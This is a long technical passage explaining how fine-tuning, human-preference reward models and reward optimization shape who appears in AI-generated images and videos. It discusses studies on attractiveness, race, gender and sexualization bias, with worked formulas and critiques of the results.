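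The main test covered 30 occupations and used Realistic Vision, a version of Stable Diffusion. In images of high-status occupations, the share of people with the two darkest skin types rose from under 2% to 30%. Across all the occupations, the average squared error against equal shares of light, medium and dark skin fell from 0.129 to 0.030. Errors also fell in three other generators.

Two rival methods did worse than no correction. EntiGen, which adds fixed phrases to the prompt, had an average error of 0.378, and 93% of the people it showed in low-status jobs had dark skin. ITI-GEN, which learns substitutes for such phrases from reference pictures, had an error of 0.335. Nizam and Davis suggest that captions seldom mention light skin because people take it for granted. If so, the words "dark skin" would have a strong effect on a generator and "light skin" almost none. They did not examine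 captions, but their explanation fits the finding that captions are more likely to state a mechanic's gender when she is a woman.

The system has weaknesses. When the target used racial statistics, the team checked only the skin tones of the results, so it doesn't know whether the hundred doctors matched the racial mix the user requested. GPT-4o's statistics may also be wrong. The team did not test whether the added words changed people's clothes or surroundings. A target describes a set of pictures, so someone who wants only one picture of a doctor gets one drawn at random from that mix.

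The method can also produce skewed results if the user wants them. The team tested "extreme" targets that gave most or all of the pictures to a single group, and the results followed the target. Such a tool would probably comply with the executive order more easily than a hidden instruction does, because the order exempts judgments that users ask for.

### Training the model towards a target

A correction made in the prompt is lost when someone runs the image model without the developer's software, but fine-tuning changes the model itself. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen et al., 2023) introduced training on a target distribution.

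Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The difficulty here is that no single picture is wrong. One male doctor is fine, and the skew exists only in the set, so Shen and colleagues calculate the loss over a batch of pictures. A classifier estimates which group each person belongs to. The program then draws a random set of labels from the target distribution and assigns them to the pictures in the way that requires the least change, a technique known as optimal transport. It repeats this for many possible draws, gives each picture the label it receives most often, and records how often that was. The loss is:

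L_align = (1/N) Σ 1[cᵢ ≥ C] × CE(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here N is the number of pictures, yᵢ is the label assigned to picture xᵢ, and cᵢ is how often the picture received that label. The bracket equals 1 if cᵢ reaches a threshold C and 0 otherwise, so the program ignores pictures with uncertain labels. h(xᵢ) is the classifier's estimate, and CE (cross-entropy) is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave the assigned label.

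For example, a batch might contain pictures of eight male and two female doctors when the target is an even split. The program ranks the pictures by how likely the classifier thinks each is to show a woman. The two women rank first and are labelled "woman" in at least 99% of draws. The third doctor, a man, gets that label in 95% of draws, the fourth in 83%, the fifth in 62% and the sixth in 38%. With a threshold of 80%, the program pushes the third and fourth doctors towards "woman", leaves the fifth and sixth alone and keeps the other four as men. If the classifier gives the third doctor a 10% chance of being a woman, that picture adds 2.3 to the sum, compared with 0.1 if the chance is 90%. Training adjusts the model to reduce the sum, then repeats the process with new batches.

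A model could also reduce this loss by ruining the pictures in ways that happen to fool the classifier. Shen and colleagues therefore add two further terms:

L = L_align + λ₁ L_img + λ₂ L_face

L_img penalizes a picture for differing too much from what the original model would have made from the same noise, and L_face penalizes unrealistic faces. The two λ values set the weight of each penalty. The method substantially reduced gender and racial skew in pictures of occupations. Gender bias fell considerably even when the team trained only five "soft tokens", which are strings of numbers that act like extra words in the prompt. The target shares need not be equal. In another test, the team balanced gender and race while aiming for 75% young people and 25% old.

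Jung and colleagues used a measure that also detects gaps in representation for groups defined by more than one trait, such as Black women. They later trained models to reduce the largest gap and reported more balanced pictures without a loss of quality.

Fine-tuning may not hold when a user changes the generator's settings. Suppose an empty prompt gives 40% men, and a developer has tuned the model so that "a photo of a doctor" gives an even split at a guidance scale of 5. Under a simplified rule for guided odds implied by Kim and colleagues' formula, the same model would produce 42% men without guidance and 60% at a scale of 10.

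The method also depends on the classifier. If the classifier relies on long hair to recognize women, the model can come closer to its target by drawing longer hair. L_align, like any measure of each group's share of the images, also does not detect caricature.

### Someone still has to choose

The developer must supply the target distribution in the loss used by Shen and colleagues, because the mathematics does not determine it. This means deciding which groups to count, how large a share each should have, and which prompts the target applies to. Park and colleagues used equal shares across three genders and seven ethnicities, and they describe the right mix as an open question that depends on context. In their scoring, an even split between men and women would still count as biased, because the third gender category would be empty.

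Even if users can choose who appears in generated images, the developer still has to set a default, because many people will type "a photo of a doctor" and never open the settings. Leaving the model's output at 91% men is one possible default.

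## How raters' choices become a reward score

In training on human preferences, raters choose between pictures, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the generator learns to make pictures that score well. Unlike fine-tuning towards a target, this does not require the developer to specify who should appear, so the share of doctors shown as women, for example, depends on what the raters happened to like and what the developer told them to look for.

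### What raters are told to judge

Researchers still use reward models trained on three collections of preference data from 2023. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) gathered the choices in *Pick-a-Pic* through a public web app. A user types a prompt, sees two pictures, and clicks the better one or marks a tie. The app then replaces the rejected picture with a new one, and the user chooses again. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired contractors to build HPD v2 for *Human Preference Score v2*. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) recruited raters through an annotation company to build ImageRewardDB for *ImageReward*.

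| | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | ImageRewardDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Pick one of two pictures, or a tie | Rank four pictures (training set) | Score four to nine pictures, then rank them |
| What raters should judge | Their own preference | "Universal and personal aesthetic appeal", including quality and match to the prompt | Match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness |
| Size | 968,965 choices | 798,090 choices | 136,892 pairs |
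| Raters | 6,394 volunteers from social media | 57 contractors | Workers from an annotation company |
| Published details about the raters | None | Gender, age, education, employment | Education |

Under the instructions for HPD v2, raters had to rank the more appealing and better-made picture higher, even when the other matched the prompt better. ImageRewardDB's instructions put more weight on fidelity, which means drawing things correctly, such as giving Spider-Man only two legs. Beauty still affected the fidelity score, because the top mark described pictures with no errors that were also "beautiful and coordinated".

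ImageRewardDB's raters could also tick a box for pictures that demeaned a protected group or showed it as inferior. More than a third of the prompts were about people, yet the raters never ticked it. They judged each picture separately, and the form had no place to record a skew across the whole set, so the pictures could still have been biased.

More recent datasets include ratings for more specific aspects of quality, but they don't add a question about who is depicted. Raters for *Z-Reward* (2026) gave separate scores for prompt match, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility, in half-point steps.

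### Who the raters were

None of the three papers gives the raters' ethnicity or nationality, but other details suggest that many of the hired raters lived in China. Wu and colleagues list wages in yuan and warn about names garbled by machine translation. The instructions by Xu and colleagues mention Chinese translations of the prompts and "the Chinese cultural environment". Pick-a-Pic's users came from Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and Kirstain and colleagues warn that these users' preferences may include biases.

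HPD v2 has the fullest description of its raters. The 57 contractors were 32 women and 25 men, and only seven were 35 or older. Each group of four pictures in the training set was ranked by one person. Each ranking yields six comparisons, and 50 labellers produced about 645,000 comparisons in this way. The data do not record who made which choice, so nobody can check whether the men and women chose differently. Answering that question would require data collected for the purpose.

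Hiring tests narrow the range of tastes further. Xu and colleagues turned away candidates who often disagreed with the researchers and with other raters. For *HPSv3* (2025), a later reward model, 20 professional artists judged 600 pairs of pictures, and raters had to match the artists' choice on at least 16 of 20 pairs to be admitted. Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair, and the model was trained on pairs where confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%. Such checks remove careless raters, but they also remove careful people with unusual taste and any pair that divides opinion.

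### From votes to a score

A reward model gives each picture a number. To learn from choices between two pictures, it needs a rule that connects the numbers to the votes, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of pictures A and B, and P is the chance that a rater picks A. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of 0.2 for A gives 55%, a lead of 1.1 gives 75% and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. Adding 10 to every score would leave P the same, because P depends only on the difference.

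In training, the reward model receives a prompt and two pictures and estimates the probability that the rater chose each one. The model is then adjusted to raise the probability of the picture the rater did choose. The loss for each vote is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is much larger when the probability was close to zero than when it was just under one half. PickScore, trained on Pick-a-Pic, and HPS v2, trained on HPD v2, both started as versions of CLIP.

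Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of portraits of doctors. The two pictures in each pair are equally sharp and match the prompt equally well, but one doctor has a kind of face called X and the other does not. Raters choose X 550 times. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. At the start, the scores are equal, so the model gives X a 50% chance.
2. Each vote for X widens the gap in proportion to 1 − P, and each vote against X narrows it in proportion to P.
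3. The two forces balance when 550 × (1 − P) = 450 × P, which gives P = 0.55.
4. The gap that produces this chance is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20.

Most raters need not care about the face. If nine in ten chose by tossing a coin and the other one in ten always picked X, X would still get 550 votes.

A gap of 0.20 is small compared with the penalty for an obvious fault. If raters reject a doctor with three arms nine times out of ten, that fault lowers the score by 2.2. But a good generator makes many pictures of about equal quality for the same prompt, and among those the face can decide which scores highest. People chose X 55 times in 100, but a program that always keeps the higher-scoring picture would keep X every time.

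Raters also have to share a preference for it to affect the reward score. If half of them favored X and the other half disfavored it equally strongly, the gap in scores would be zero. A reward model trained on pooled votes learns the raters' average preference, which is why it can predict choices better than a person can. On the HPD v2 test set, HPS v2 predicted raters' choices correctly 83.3% of the time, while one rater's choices matched another's 78.1% of the time.

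### The pull of attractive faces

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, traced a shared preference for attractive faces from raters to reward models to generated pictures. They recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces that were presented as AI-generated, though half the faces were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and the others by "aesthetic preference". Participants then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

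The main test compared only the two real photographs in each set, since neither could contain a generator's mistakes. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, whether they were judging aesthetics (p = 0.0006) or fidelity (p = 0.0018). Only the fidelity result is evidence of bias, because participants judging aesthetics were free to reward an attractive face. The effect was stronger under the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028), so careful wording may reduce the bias but didn't remove it. Familiar faces had no clear advantage.

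The study had 47 participants, only about half of them under each instruction, which is too few to estimate precisely how large the effect is or how much the wording matters. Participants also rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so some may have given higher ratings to faces they had already placed first.

Mannering and colleagues then used the participants' choices to simulate a leaderboard like Arena's, which ranks generators by Elo rating. Elo uses the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, where 174 points equal a score gap of 1. The simulation matched less attractive real faces (average rating 34) against more attractive generated faces (average 68). Over 10,000 runs, the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning two comparisons in three. Among participants told to judge fidelity, the lead was still 117 points.

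When the real faces were the more attractive team, they led by only 12 Elo points, but the attractiveness gap was also much smaller, at 10 points instead of 34. A straight line through the two results would put the generated faces about 19 Elo points ahead at equal attractiveness. Participants apparently did not see the real photographs as better made, which weakens the claim that attractiveness outweighed quality. Because the teams were chosen to differ in attractiveness, the simulation shows how a leaderboard could go wrong but doesn't measure an error in Arena's.

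#### The same liking in reward models

To test reward models, the researchers took 100 portraits and used an editing model to strengthen or weaken one of 40 labelled attributes at a time, such as "young" or "wearing lipstick". This produced 16,000 pictures. They then measured how closely each reward model's score followed the strength of the edit.

| Reward model | Correlation with "attractive" | Other strong correlations |
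|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Chubby −0.58, oval face 0.49 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Young 0.56, oval face 0.55 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Oval face 0.47, chubby −0.45 |
| MPS | 0.49 | Pointy nose 0.49, chubby −0.46 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes −0.39, wearing a necklace −0.34 |

Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the reward score in four of the five models, though in MPS it tied with a pointy nose. It ranked fourth in ImageReward, whose instructions to raters were the least concerned with personal taste. This is consistent with the effect of wording in the experiment with people, but ImageReward also differs from the other models in its raters, images and starting model.

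An edit meant to make a face more attractive may also make it look younger or make the picture cleaner. The researchers therefore scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, the only one of the five reward models trained partly on real pictures. In two collections, the correlation between attractiveness and score was 0.35, so attractiveness accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores. That share is modest, but attractiveness was still the best predictor among the 40 attributes.

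"Attractive" was not among the five attributes most closely linked to scores from CLIP, the model PickScore was developed from. This suggests that PickScore's higher scores for attractive faces came from the raters' choices used in preference training.

Reward models can pass this preference on to a generator. Mannering and colleagues gave the generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. Predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is supposed to reward images that match the prompt, but it increased as the images stopped matching it. In this and other tests, faces also became younger and more feminine, although no rater had explicitly voted for that change.

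These results may explain the unusually attractive faces that Alvero and colleagues found across 23 generators. The link is unproven because commercial developers seldom disclose which reward models they use.

#### Taking attractiveness out of the score

Mannering and colleagues also tried to correct the scores afterwards. They trained a separate program to predict a face's attractiveness, A, and replaced the original score S with an adjusted one:

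adjusted score = S + β₀A + β₁

The program chooses the two β values to keep the new scores close to the old ones while making them carry as little information as possible about attractiveness. If attractive faces gain 0.2, the adjustment subtracts roughly that much. The program set the values using 1,000 pictures from each of five generators, and the values were tested on another 9,000 from each. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between attractiveness and the HPSv3 score fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all the combinations tested, no remaining correlation exceeded 0.11.

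The correction needs no new votes, but it relies on the program that predicts attractiveness. That program agreed with human labels on 81% of test faces, and it learned from particular people's ideas of beauty. The correction also adjusts only for attractiveness, so if raters favor young faces for other reasons, that preference stays in the score.

Preventing the bias during collection would be better. The researchers suggest asking raters about fidelity, having them score several qualities separately, and experimenting with time limits. Participants who took longer showed less bias, but the link was not statistically significant.

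### A score for beauty alone

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor scores a picture's beauty without reading the prompt. Mannering and colleagues included it as a comparison because, they wrote, it was not trained on human preferences, although it did learn from human ratings of single pictures instead of pairs. Developers use it to filter training data and to judge generated pictures. Early versions of Stable Diffusion trained on pictures it had selected.

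*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) compared about 1.2 billion web pictures that scored at least 4.5 with the roughly 625,000 that scored at least 6.5, a common cut-off for high quality. Captions mentioning women appeared in the top group more often than chance would predict, and captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people less often. The word "woman" or "women" appeared in 15,706 captions in the top group, "lesbian" in 20 and "non-binary" in none.

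Hong and colleagues found the opposite when they filtered pictures with CLIP, which raised men's share. A developer who used both filters might end up with a fairly even count of men and women. But the pictures of women would have been selected for beauty, which doesn't help produce pictures of women as surgeons or mechanics. Captions mentioning African or Asian people also did better than those mentioning Europeans, though Taylor and colleagues note that captions may leave whiteness unstated.

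The team also scored 249,351 pictures of objects in New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 reached 6.5, and 60 of those were Japanese woodblock prints. No African, Islamic or ancient Egyptian work reached 6.5, but neither did any Greek or Roman work, and only one of 37,709 pieces of European sculpture and decorative art did. Taylor and colleagues see a Western view of art in these results, but the predictor also gives higher scores to flat, realistic pictures, which explains part of them.

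The ratings behind the predictor came from a narrow group. About 60% of its training pictures were photographs from an English-language competition site, with around 210 ratings each. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 enthusiasts, and the 50 most active gave 87.4% of those ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the rest, which were chosen to teach the predictor about pictures containing text. Christoph Schuhmann, who founded LAION, built the predictor alone and said he weighted the three collections by his "subjective taste".

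Averaging the votes removed still more of the variety. The photography data recorded how much voters disagreed about each picture, and they tended to disagree more about unconventional ones. The predictor was trained to predict only the average, so it gives similar scores to a picture that everyone finds ordinary and one that half the voters love and half dislike.

### Whose views text reward models favor

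Reward models for chatbots learn in the same way from pairs of written answers, and their developers disclose little more about the raters. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), which examines bias against African American Language in these models, notes that outsiders can rarely find out who labelled the data.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models' scores with Americans' answers to 493 survey questions. Elle had each model score every possible answer, converted the scores into percentages, and measured how close these were to the answers of 60 groups. The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but ranking the groups by closeness tended to give a similar order for each model, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education.

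That ranking doesn't show that Southerners rated the training data. If a model scores all the answers to a question similarly, its percentages will be nearly equal, and it will look closest to whichever group is most divided. The agreement between models was also weak for some traits, with a correlation of 0.3 across ethnic groups.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, gave reward models pairs of sentences, one that fitted a stereotype and one that went against it. Leading models preferred the sentence that went against the stereotype for race and religion, but the stereotyped one for gender and occupation. Averaging the four categories hides this difference. Across 24 models, those with higher scores on a standard benchmark avoided racial stereotypes more often (a correlation of 0.56) but gender stereotypes less often (−0.37). A developer who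 picks the top-ranked reward model may therefore get one that is more inclined to favor gender stereotypes, such as male doctors and female nurses.

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and some of its preferences come from that model rather than from raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) traced differences between ten reward models to the language models they were built on. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored "freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same preference data. When the researchers trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, the difference appeared again and was hard to train away. Recruiting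 a wider range of raters would leave this source of bias in place unless their votes were numerous and consistent enough to override it.

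## How training towards a reward changes who is depicted

A reward model scores images, and those scores change who is depicted only when a developer uses them to retrain the generator or to adjust the random noise it starts from. Retraining can make nearly all the doctors in the pictures members of one demographic group even when raters only slightly preferred that group, and it can leave an existing skew unchanged when raters had no preference.

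### How a small preference grows

A generator trained only to score highly would end up making just the few pictures that score best. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original generator. Training then tries to maximize:

average reward − β × drift

The drift is a quantity called the KL divergence. For each picture, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average over everything the new generator makes. If nothing has changed, the drift is zero. The number β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. The generator that does best by this rule follows a simple formula:

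new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The last step is therefore to rescale the results so they add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves the formula in a few lines of calculus. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work in control theory from the 2000s, which researchers who fine-tune language models later largely rediscovered.

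With only two groups, the formula becomes a rule about odds:

new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

In the portraits of doctors, raters chose face X 55 times in 100, which gave X a lead of about 0.2 in the reward score. If the generator draws X in half its pictures before training and β is 0.1, the lead divided by β is 2. Since exp(2) is about 7.4, the trained generator draws about 7.4 doctors with X for every one without it, which changes the split from 50:50 to about 88:12.

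The next table shows why training stops there. It counts the reward for X as 0.2 and the reward for other faces as 0.

| Share of pictures with X | Average reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 88% | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.143 |
| 100% | 0.200 | 0.069 | 0.131 |

Going from 88% to 100% would still raise the average reward, but the penalty would rise by more.

The result depends heavily on β. With a β of 1, X would appear in 55% of pictures, as often as raters chose it. With 0.2 the share would be 73%, and with 0.05 it would be 98%. A developer who weakens the penalty to get sharper pictures also strengthens the effect of every other preference in the score, including any for a type of face. Reward models use different scales, so whether a β of 0.1 is weak or strong depends on the reward model.

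### Why a neutral reward leaves a skew alone

Suppose that a generator depicts 80% of doctors as men and that the reward model scores men and women equally. The gap in scores is zero, and because exp(0) is 1, the split stays at 80:20. Raters with no preference about gender therefore don't correct an existing skew. To correct it, they would have to favor the smaller group.

They wouldn't have to favor it by much. The table starts from 80% men and keeps β at 0.1.

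| How often raters choose the woman | Her lead in the reward score | Women after training |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.20 | 3% |
| 50% | 0 | 20% |
| 53.5% | 0.14 | 50% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 65% |

Moving ten votes in a hundred changes the outcome from almost no women to a clear majority of women. Correcting the skew through raters' preferences would be hard to do accurately, because how strong those preferences need to be depends on both β and the original skew.

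GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that training can reduce variety even when it reaches its goal, because the loss can be built into the goal. The goal depends on the reward, the original model, and the type and strength of the penalty. They find that under common settings, such as a weak penalty or equal rewards for every correct answer, the goal tends to concentrate on a few outputs. Equal rewards can have this effect because they preserve any concentration already in the original model, as in the 80:20 example.

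*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward causes the collapse and that the drift penalty only counteracts it. The paper instead proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that common outcomes receive less reward. Each outcome's share then becomes proportional to its original reward. If a developer treated men and women as the outcomes, equal rewards would produce equal shares whatever the initial split. But the developer would have to specify which groups to balance, as in fine-tuning towards a target.

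This arithmetic describes an ideal end point. Real training usually stops earlier, and a generator can't adjust each group's share without affecting the rest of the picture. The experiments below show how well the formula holds in practice.

### Changing the noise instead of the generator

A developer can also leave the generator unchanged and improve one picture at a time. ReNO makes a picture from random noise, calculates which small change to the noise would raise the picture's reward score, makes that change and repeats. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used ReNO to study how this process affects the person in the picture.

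They needed a varied set of people to start with, which generators rarely produce from open prompts. The experiment therefore had four steps:

1. FLUX.1-dev made 360 reference pictures from prompts that named a race, a gender and one of 15 jobs, such as "an Asian female doctor".
2. The researchers searched for starting noise that would make a different generator draw a similar person from a prompt that named only the job and setting.
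3. ReNO adjusted that noise for 100 rounds to raise the score, using the same open prompt.
4. Software classified the person before and after by comparing the picture with photographs of real people who had reported their own race and gender.

The experiment used three generators that make a picture in a single step: SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α. The table gives the average share of non-white people whom the software classified as white afterwards.

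| Reward model | Non-white people who became white |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

People who were white at the start nearly always stayed white. Optimization also changed gender, turning more than 39% of the women into men with ImageReward and more than 26% with CLIP. None of the prompts mentioned race or gender, so matching them better did not require changing either.

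Developers use this kind of optimization to enhance pictures. Someone who asked for a better version of a picture of a Black doctor could get a white doctor back.

Unusual starting noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the shift towards white people. Abdel Magid and colleagues had to search for noise that produced, say, a Black female doctor, so almost any change to it might return the generator to its white default. But in that case, lowering the score should have restored the default too. When the researchers lowered it, the non-white people mostly remained non-white, and with HPS and ImageReward, more people of other races also became Black.

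Optimizing for CLIP's score turned 36% of non-white people white, even though CLIP had no training on preferences, so replacing the raters would not remove that effect. However, the difference between 89% and 36% doesn't measure how much the raters added, because the experiment used ReNO's standard weights for each reward model, and nothing ensured that the three scores had equal influence on the images. The software that classified the people was also built on CLIP.

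Mannering and colleagues optimized noise that was not specially chosen, and the faces became younger and more feminine. Among 300 pictures from PixArt-α that they optimized with HPSv2.1, 61 faces changed from male to female and three changed from female to male. Every face was white before and after, so this test couldn't detect a shift in race.

They also retrained a generator of celebrity-style portraits to score highly on PickScore, then compared 1,000 pictures made from the same noise before and after. Retraining caused the same shift in age and gender, and it also often turned non-white faces white. The gender shift was the opposite of the one Abdel Magid and colleagues found with ImageReward and CLIP, perhaps because the prompts in that study named jobs. A preference for attractive faces might favor women in a plain portrait, while the score for a picture of a pilot or a politician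 would also reflect associations with the job.

### Less clothing for women

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested sexualization with separate prompts for full-body photos. These prompts did specify a gender, and some also specified a race or one of 35 activities and settings, such as eating a pizza or riding a bike. A classifier labeled each picture as neutral or as one of three levels of sexual content. Separate software measured how much of the visible person, excluding the face, was bare skin.

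PickScore had the largest effect. On average, optimizing for it raised the share of non-neutral pictures by 19 percentage points for women and 7 points for men. Bare skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. With PixArt-α, the overall share of non-neutral pictures rose by 25 points. After optimization, some people appeared naked, although the prompts contained nothing sexual.

ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic score produced a similar gap between women and men on SD-Turbo. The classifier might be more likely to label pictures of women as sexual than pictures of men, but the separate measurement of skin shows that the pictures themselves changed.

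The extra nudity probably comes from PickScore's training dataset, Pick-a-Pic, for which volunteers wrote their own prompts. An earlier audit led by Abdel Magid found child sexual abuse material in the dataset. Neither audit traced the extra nudity to particular votes, so this explanation is unproved. Counting men and women would not reveal the problem, because the prompts fixed the person's gender.

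### Scores that follow occupational stereotypes

To see where such shifts come from, Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored pictures without optimizing anything. They used three collections of matched pictures in which the people differ mainly in race or gender. For each prompt, they used a regression to estimate how much each attribute changed the score. They tested five reward models: PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, CLIP and VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.

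Job titles produced the widest gender gaps. On average, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gaps named an occupation. The gaps also tracked American employment figures, with men's faces generally scoring higher for jobs that mostly men do and women's faces for jobs that mostly women do, such as nurse and receptionist. However, men's faces still scored higher in a substantial number of mostly female jobs, while women's faces did not have the same advantage in mostly male jobs.

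Under the odds formula, gaps like these would exaggerate stereotypes. Suppose a generator draws 70% men in one job and 30% in another, and the score favors each job's majority by 0.05. With a β of 0.1, the shares of men become 79% and 21%. Men and women still appear equally often overall, but both jobs become more segregated.

The effect was weaker in pictures with uniforms and workplaces than in plain portraits. The person's gender seems to affect the score more when little else in the picture fits the word "nurse". In a picture with scrubs and a hospital ward, the score can also depend on those details.

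Raters can't be the only source of these gaps, since CLIP and VQAScore were not trained on preferences. A reward model that checks whether a picture matches "a photo of a nurse" has learned what pictures of nurses usually contain, so a woman in the picture can raise the score even though the prompt doesn't mention one.

For race, the pattern depended less on the prompt. HPS and ImageReward ranked white people highest and Asian people lowest, even for words such as "dishonest", so they seem to favor white faces in general. VQAScore's rankings matched a stereotype more closely, with white people above Black people for positive words and below them for negative ones.

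### From votes to videos

Abdel Magid and colleagues started with reward models that were already trained. Cai and colleagues traced the skew from the preference data to the reward models and then to video generators trained on those models' scores.

#### The preference data

One study examined pairs of pictures from HPD v2 and Pick-a-Pic that showed people doing everyday activities, with a man in one picture and a woman in the other. In HPD v2, raters favored the man in 18 of the 26 activities with enough pairs. In Pick-a-Pic, users favored the woman in 11 of 18. If people had no preference and each activity were equally likely to lean either way, the man would be favored in at least 18 of 26 activities about 4% of the time, and the woman in at least 11 of 18 about 24% of the time. The evidence that Pick-a-Pic's users favored women is therefore weak.

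White people appeared in 43.3% of the preferred pictures in HPD v2 and 40.1% of those in Pick-a-Pic, which Cai and colleagues interpret as a strong preference for white people. But they don't report what share of all the pictures showed white people. If that share was also 43% in HPD v2, raters choosing at random would have produced the same result, and if it was 60%, raters favored everyone else. The share could easily have been high, since image generators from that period often depicted mostly white people.

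A fairer test would use only pairs in which one person is white and the other is not, as the researchers did for gender. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the 43% reflects raters' preferences rather than the selection of pictures they were shown.

#### The reward models

Cai and colleagues generated pictures of people doing 42 activities, with 100 pictures for each combination of activity, ethnic group and gender. They used four models to score the pictures against prompts that did not mention gender, then subtracted the average score for women from the average for men, measured in standard deviations. CLIP, the starting point for the other three models, had a difference of −0.07, which is close to neutral. The difference was +0.60 for HPSv2.0, a strong lean towards men, −0.10 for HPSv2.1 and −0.12 for PickScore.

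HPSv2.0 was trained on HPD v2, so its gender lean matches the one in that dataset's votes. PickScore leans slightly towards women, as its training data do, but its average was not reliably different from CLIP's. The training data for HPSv2.1 are unpublished. Two versions of the same reward model can differ on gender by 0.7 standard deviations, and a developer who upgrades may not know it.

Cai and colleagues converted the scores for seven ethnic groups into shares, so that equal treatment would give each group about 14%. HPSv2.0 gave white people about 10%, the lowest share, and Middle Eastern people about 17%, the highest. CLIP had given white people 16%, so training on HPD v2's votes lowered their relative score. That would be odd if HPD v2's raters had strongly preferred white people, so the 43% probably reflects the pool more than the raters.

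#### The video generators

Finally, the researchers trained VCM-VC2, a fast video generator derived from VideoCrafter-2, for 200 steps towards each reward model's score. Training also included the usual objective of reconstructing real videos, which helps to limit drift. They measured gender with prompts that named an ethnic group, such as "an East Asian person", and race with prompts that asked only for "a person". The gender score runs from −1 for all women to 1 for all men.

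| Training | Lean in the reward model | Gender score of the videos | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on a reward | – | 0.80 | 90% | 89% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 0.91 | 96% | 87% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 0.23 | 61% | 93% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 0.37 | 69% | 88% |

The white shares in the table correct for the study's changing baseline. Without this correction, HPSv2.0 would seem to cut the excess of white people by 27 percentage points instead of about two. The article's text reports a large fall in Latino representation under HPSv2.1, but the number it quotes, −0.4352, is the change in the gender score for Latino people. No Latino people appeared in response to open prompts before or after that training.

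The gender results support the central idea that a generator shifts in the direction of its reward model's bias. They also show that a small bias can have a large effect. HPSv2.1's bias was only a tenth of a standard deviation, yet men's share fell from 90% to 61%.

However, the sizes of the shifts don't fit the odds formula. HPSv2.0's lean was six times as strong as HPSv2.1's, but it changed the odds of seeing a man by a factor of 2.4, compared with nearly 6 for HPSv2.1. One possible reason is that the researchers measured the leans on still pictures from FLUX, whereas training applied the scores to video frames. A developer who audits a reward model may be able to predict the direction of a shift but not its size.

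The direction of the shift is also uncertain when other parts of training change. Cai and colleagues tested T2V-Turbo-V1, a published generator that its developers had trained with HPSv2.1 and two video models. It had moved towards men, with a gender score of 0.83 compared with 0.76 for VideoCrafter-2, the model it came from. Training with HPSv2.1 alone had moved VCM-VC2 strongly towards women, so the two video models, or other differences in training, must have outweighed the effect of HPSv2.1.

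Race changed much less than gender. Each percentage of white people is based on 420 clips, so differences of a few points could be chance. Before training, about 1% of people were Black and 2% were East Asian, but after training with either version of HPS, everyone was white or Middle Eastern. After training with PickScore, a few people were Black, East Asian or Latino. Cai and colleagues call the PickScore results the most equitable, although 88% of the people were still white.

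Training also made each person's appearance steadier within a clip. The share of clips in which every sampled frame had the same ethnic label rose from 57% to 83% with HPSv2.1. For gender labels, training with HPSv2.0 raised the share from 89% to 98%. This improves quality, since viewers want a character whose appearance doesn't change. Cai and colleagues warn that it can also make a skew harder to notice, because the stereotyped person no longer changes between frames, which would look like an obvious mistake.

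### Why the studies disagree about HPS and race

Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS ranked white people highest and that optimizing for it changed 89% of the non-white people depicted to white. In the video study, HPSv2.0 scored white people lowest, and training on it barely changed their share.

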